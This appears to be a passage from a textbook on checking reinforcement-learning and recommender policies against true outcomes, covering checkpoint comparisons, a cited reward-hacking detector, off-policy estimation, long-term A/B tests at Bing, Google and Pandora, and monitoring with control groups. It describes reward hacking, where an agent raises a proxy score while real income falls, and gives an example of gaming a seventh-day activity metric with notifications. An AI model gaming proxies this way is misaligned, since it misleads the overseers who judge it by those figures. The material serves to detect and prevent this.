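Training programs usually save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. Designers can score each checkpoint on both the training objective and the outcome measure. The table shows four possible checkpoints from the workshop at γ = 0.8. Whenever the bench is free, the agent can wait a day, take a small order or take a large order.

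| Checkpoint | Waits | Takes a small order | Takes a large order | Discounted return | Income per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.68 | 1.56 |
| 2 | never | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.02 | 1.67 |
| 3 | never | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3.03 | 1.40 |
| 4 | never | always | never | 3.05 | 1.00 |

Both measures rise at first, because the agent learns not to waste time. After the second checkpoint, the training score rises by less than 1% while income falls by 40%. A chart of the training score alone would show steady progress. The owner could use the second checkpoint for now, but it still earns less than large orders would, so the designers should correct the objective.

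Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, automate this kind of check. One of their six detectors tracks the correlation between the proxy and the true objective over windows of 50 time steps, and raises an alarm when the correlation falls more than 0.5 below the level expected from early training. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the six detectors together caught 81.7% of the real cases of reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. If reward hacking is rarer in practice than in those episodes, a larger share of the alarms will be false. The correlation detector also needs a measurement of the true objective during training, which many designers don't have.

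### A test on used cars

The main experiment by Cho and colleagues judges policies by an outcome measure they were not trained on directly. A simulated used-car dealer decides how many cars to order in each period and what prices to offer each customer. One policy learns to order and another learns to set prices. The ordering policy's reward is the period's profit divided by a constant. The pricing policy's reward is the margin on each sale, minus penalties for holding stock and for running out.

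Cho and colleagues compare the results by profit in dollars, which is the margin on all sales minus storage costs, ordering costs and a penalty for lost sales. They combine two ways of ordering with two ways of pricing. Ordering is either learned or follows a standard rule that refills stock to a target based on recent demand, and pricing is either learned or a fixed markup of 30%.

Each combination ran for 3,000 periods with 30 random seeds. For each seed, all four combinations faced the same customers and disruptions to demand and supply. The table gives total profit in millions of dollars with 95% intervals. It excludes the first 450 periods, while the learned policies stabilize.

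| Disruptions | Rules for both | Learned pricing only | Learned ordering only | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520.5 ± 0.4 | 648.3 ± 20.2 | 526.8 ± 0.9 | 672.8 ± 18.0 |
| Demand | 517.2 ± 0.4 | 667.2 ± 14.4 | 522.9 ± 0.9 | 677.1 ± 23.9 |
| Supply | 469.5 ± 0.6 | 628.2 ± 32.5 | 480.1 ± 0.8 | 609.2 ± 24.5 |
| Demand and supply | 467.3 ± 0.5 | 608.7 ± 31.6 | 480.0 ± 0.7 | 664.7 ± 22.6 |

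When both demand and supply were disrupted, learning both decisions earned 9.2% more than learning only prices. In a second experiment, with a disruption lasting 300 periods, it earned 11.8% more during the disruption ($210,100 a period compared with $187,900). Cho and colleagues also calculated how much learning both decisions adds beyond the sum of the gains from learning each one alone. During the long disruption this was $14,200 a period, with a paired interval from −$5,200 to $33,600, so it may have been zero. During the recovery it was $53,400, with an interval from $30,400 to $76,400.

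Without disruptions, the margin of error in the table is 0.4 million with two fixed rules and 20.2 million with learned pricing, although both faced the same customers. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the learning process, and sharing random events can't cancel it. If we treat the runs as unpaired, the lead of 56 million under both disruptions is clear because it exceeds its margin of about 39 million, but the lead of 24.5 million without disruptions is smaller than its margin of about 27 million.

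Part of the gain from learned pricing may come from charging more. The fully learned system mostly sold cars for an average of $22,500 to $23,500, compared with $20,000 to $21,000 under the fixed markup, so a higher fixed markup might have produced some of the same gain. The profit measure also deducts a car's purchase price only when the car sells, so an unsold car adds only storage costs. A dealer who pays for cars on delivery would need to check whether the result holds without this assumption. Since nobody knows the best possible profit, the experiment can rank the four combinations but can't measure their objective gaps.

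### Estimating a policy from old records

Sometimes designers have no good simulator and can't risk trying a new policy on real customers. They may still have records of what an older policy did. A method called importance sampling uses these to estimate what the new policy would have earned. It gives each recorded run the weight

w = the product, over all decisions in the run, of π(a|s)/b(a|s)

where b(a|s) is the probability with which the old policy took the recorded action and π(a|s) is the probability under the new policy. Runs that the new policy would produce more often thus count more. The average of w times the return is a correct estimate on average, provided that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

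This works well only for short runs. Suppose the owner used to choose between small and large orders by tossing a coin, and the new policy takes only large ones. A recorded run of ten orders is useful only if all ten were large, which happens once in 1,024 runs on average. A three-year run has 109 orders, and the chance that all of them were large is practically zero. Even a modest change is hard to judge over long runs. If the new policy takes large orders 60% of the time, 1,000 recorded runs of 100 orders each give only about as much information as 20 runs of the new policy.

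In the workshop, the designers can avoid this by estimating the average payment and duration for each size of order, because one order doesn't affect the next. For more complicated tasks, they can fit a model of the environment to the records and run the new policy in it. The estimate depends on how accurate the model is in situations that the new policy creates but the old one rarely did. For example, if the owner never installed the machine, the designers can't learn from the records what it would earn.

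The records must also include every factor that influenced both the old decisions and the outcome. If the owner took large orders only from customers known to pay, and the records omit this, large orders will look safer than they are.

Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, show that such hidden influences can reverse a conclusion. They compared estimates from the ordinary records of Pandora, an internet radio service, with the results of a randomised experiment on almost 35 million listeners. The number of ads people hear on Pandora depends partly on whether advertisers want to reach them at that time, so listeners who hear many ads may differ from others in many ways. In the records, more advertising appeared to reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment it increased them. Estimates from the records also overstated how much advertising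 reduces listening. Several standard statistical corrections often failed to remove such errors.

Designers can make future records more useful by having the current system choose at random in a small share of low-risk cases and recording the probability of each choice.

### Early warnings from Bing and Google

Search companies had similar problems when people, rather than learning agents, chose the changes. They usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version.

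*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search more often to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now useful by comparison. Bing's main long-term goals included its share of all queries and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by the short-term figures.

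To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The test's design fixes the number of users in each group, so the test can't measure a change in that number. A fall in queries per session is ambiguous, since it can mean that people found the answer sooner or that they gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if people are satisfied and come back. Kohavi and colleagues made that measure a key part of Bing's outcome measure and advised against using revenue alone.

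They assumed that the bug would have driven users away in the long run, but the test didn't show this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment that supports the assumption. When Bing made its results worse on purpose, users put more effort into rewording their queries but gradually came back less often.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a method Google developed to measure such gradual changes. A user who sees more ads will probably click on more of them at first, but may later learn to ignore them. A simple A/B test mixes the two effects. To separate them, Google showed two groups different ads for months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned.

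This method produces no result until the test ends. Google therefore also picked a new group at random each day and showed it the new ads for that day only. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same kind of ads, but only the long-term group had had time to get used to them.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) reports that users' willingness to click on ads changed with the relevance of the ads they had seen earlier and the quality of the pages those ads linked to. It approached its new level along a roughly exponential curve. Google then cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, and the paper describes the effect on the business as positive. The experiments compared groups of users, so they could not capture how advertisers would react.

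Google's studies usually lasted about three months, which is too short in some settings. At Pandora, listeners' sensitivity to advertising over 21 months was three times what a one-month test would have found. In a later Pandora experiment by Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025), the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months.

### How often short tests give the wrong sign

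Sigerson and colleagues collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought an effect rarely changes from positive to negative over time. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook removed several quality checks, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube found the opposite pattern when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Viewing fell by 0.5% within three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

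An effect can also change a lot in size without changing sign. On social media, the effect of a new ranking on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the gap to the final size shrinks exponentially, a one-week test shows only about 15% of the final effect.

The 95% figure may be too reassuring for reinforcement learning, because it covers changes that people proposed, not ones that an agent found. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform that judges changes by activity on the seventh day. In past tests, seventh-day activity may have predicted activity on day 60, but somebody can raise it simply by sending a notification every seven days. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad, so long-running tests are not a typical sample.

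*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system for the Chinese video app Kuaishou, designed to maximise the long-term value of the relationship between viewers and creators. In a test on 20% of users, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The test ran from November to December 2024, which is too short to show whether the gains last.

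### When the system learns from the test

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a test whose effects continued after it ended. In 2022, a large Chinese video platform wanted people to use it less late at night, so 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week, the platform made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users, until each user had seen one.

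Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, night use was still 3.6% higher.

They attribute this to the recommendation system, which keeps learning from what people watch. Some users liked the celebrity videos more than the system had predicted, so it showed them more entertainment afterwards. The share of gaming videos in their feeds, for instance, was almost 4% higher than in the comparison group, both during the campaign and over the following eight weeks. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the test gained the most.

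The changes in people's feeds are good evidence that the system adapted, but they don't show that its adaptation caused the whole increase. Users also watched a larger share of the videos the system offered them in almost every category, which could mean that the system chose better videos or that users' habits had changed. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the whole effect came from this difference, a single short video nearly doubled night use among the people who saw it because of the campaign.

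Designers who test a change in a system that is still learning should therefore keep measuring the outcome after the change ends. They should also measure outcomes that the change wasn't meant to affect.

### Monitoring the policy in use

Once a policy is in use, a long-running control group shows what would have happened without it. The operator keeps a small random share of users on the old policy or a simple rule, and compares outcomes for everyone assigned to each group, including those who leave. The control policy shouldn't learn from the other group's data, or the two policies may become more alike. But Sigerson and colleagues note that separating the data can make the test differ from normal operation, because each version then learns from less or different data. If the operator keeps changing the main policy, the comparison gives the combined effect of all the changes.

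The control group has to be large enough for an operator to detect a change in the outcome. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), changes in ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within one to six months. The operator needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 in each for an effect of 0.01. A 1% change overall may also reflect a 10% change for a tenth of the users.

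The workshop has only one bench, so it can't run two policies at once. It could run the learned policy and a simple rule in separate 60-day periods, in random order. This works for testing the choice between orders but not the decision about the machine, because the machine's effect would carry over into the next period.

The designers should also keep a written record of the objective. It should contain:

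- the outcome measure, the limits and who agreed to them
- the rewards, the proxy weights, the discount factor and the length of a step
- any clipping, rescaling, time limits or averaging in the code
- the test results, including the estimated objective gap
- the facts that would change the ranking of policies

In the workshop, such facts include the price of a large order and the length of a step. If the price falls below 10, small orders earn more per day, but an agent that has stopped learning would keep taking large ones.

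Finally, the owner and the designers should agree in advance when to stop the policy. The best plan within the owner's limit on late orders, which takes equal numbers of both sizes, still has eight or more late orders in about 45% of three-year periods, so stopping at the eighth would often end a good plan through bad luck. Stopping at the thirteenth would do this only about 3% of the time, but a real problem would last longer. If the haulier started to deliver one large order in five late instead of one in ten, the eighth late order would come after about 600 days on average and the thirteenth after about 975.

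The agreement should also name a fallback policy and someone with the authority to switch to it. Alternating between small and large orders wouldn't be a safe fallback, because with the less reliable haulier one order in ten would be late. Taking only small orders would earn less, but customers collect those themselves, so none would be late.
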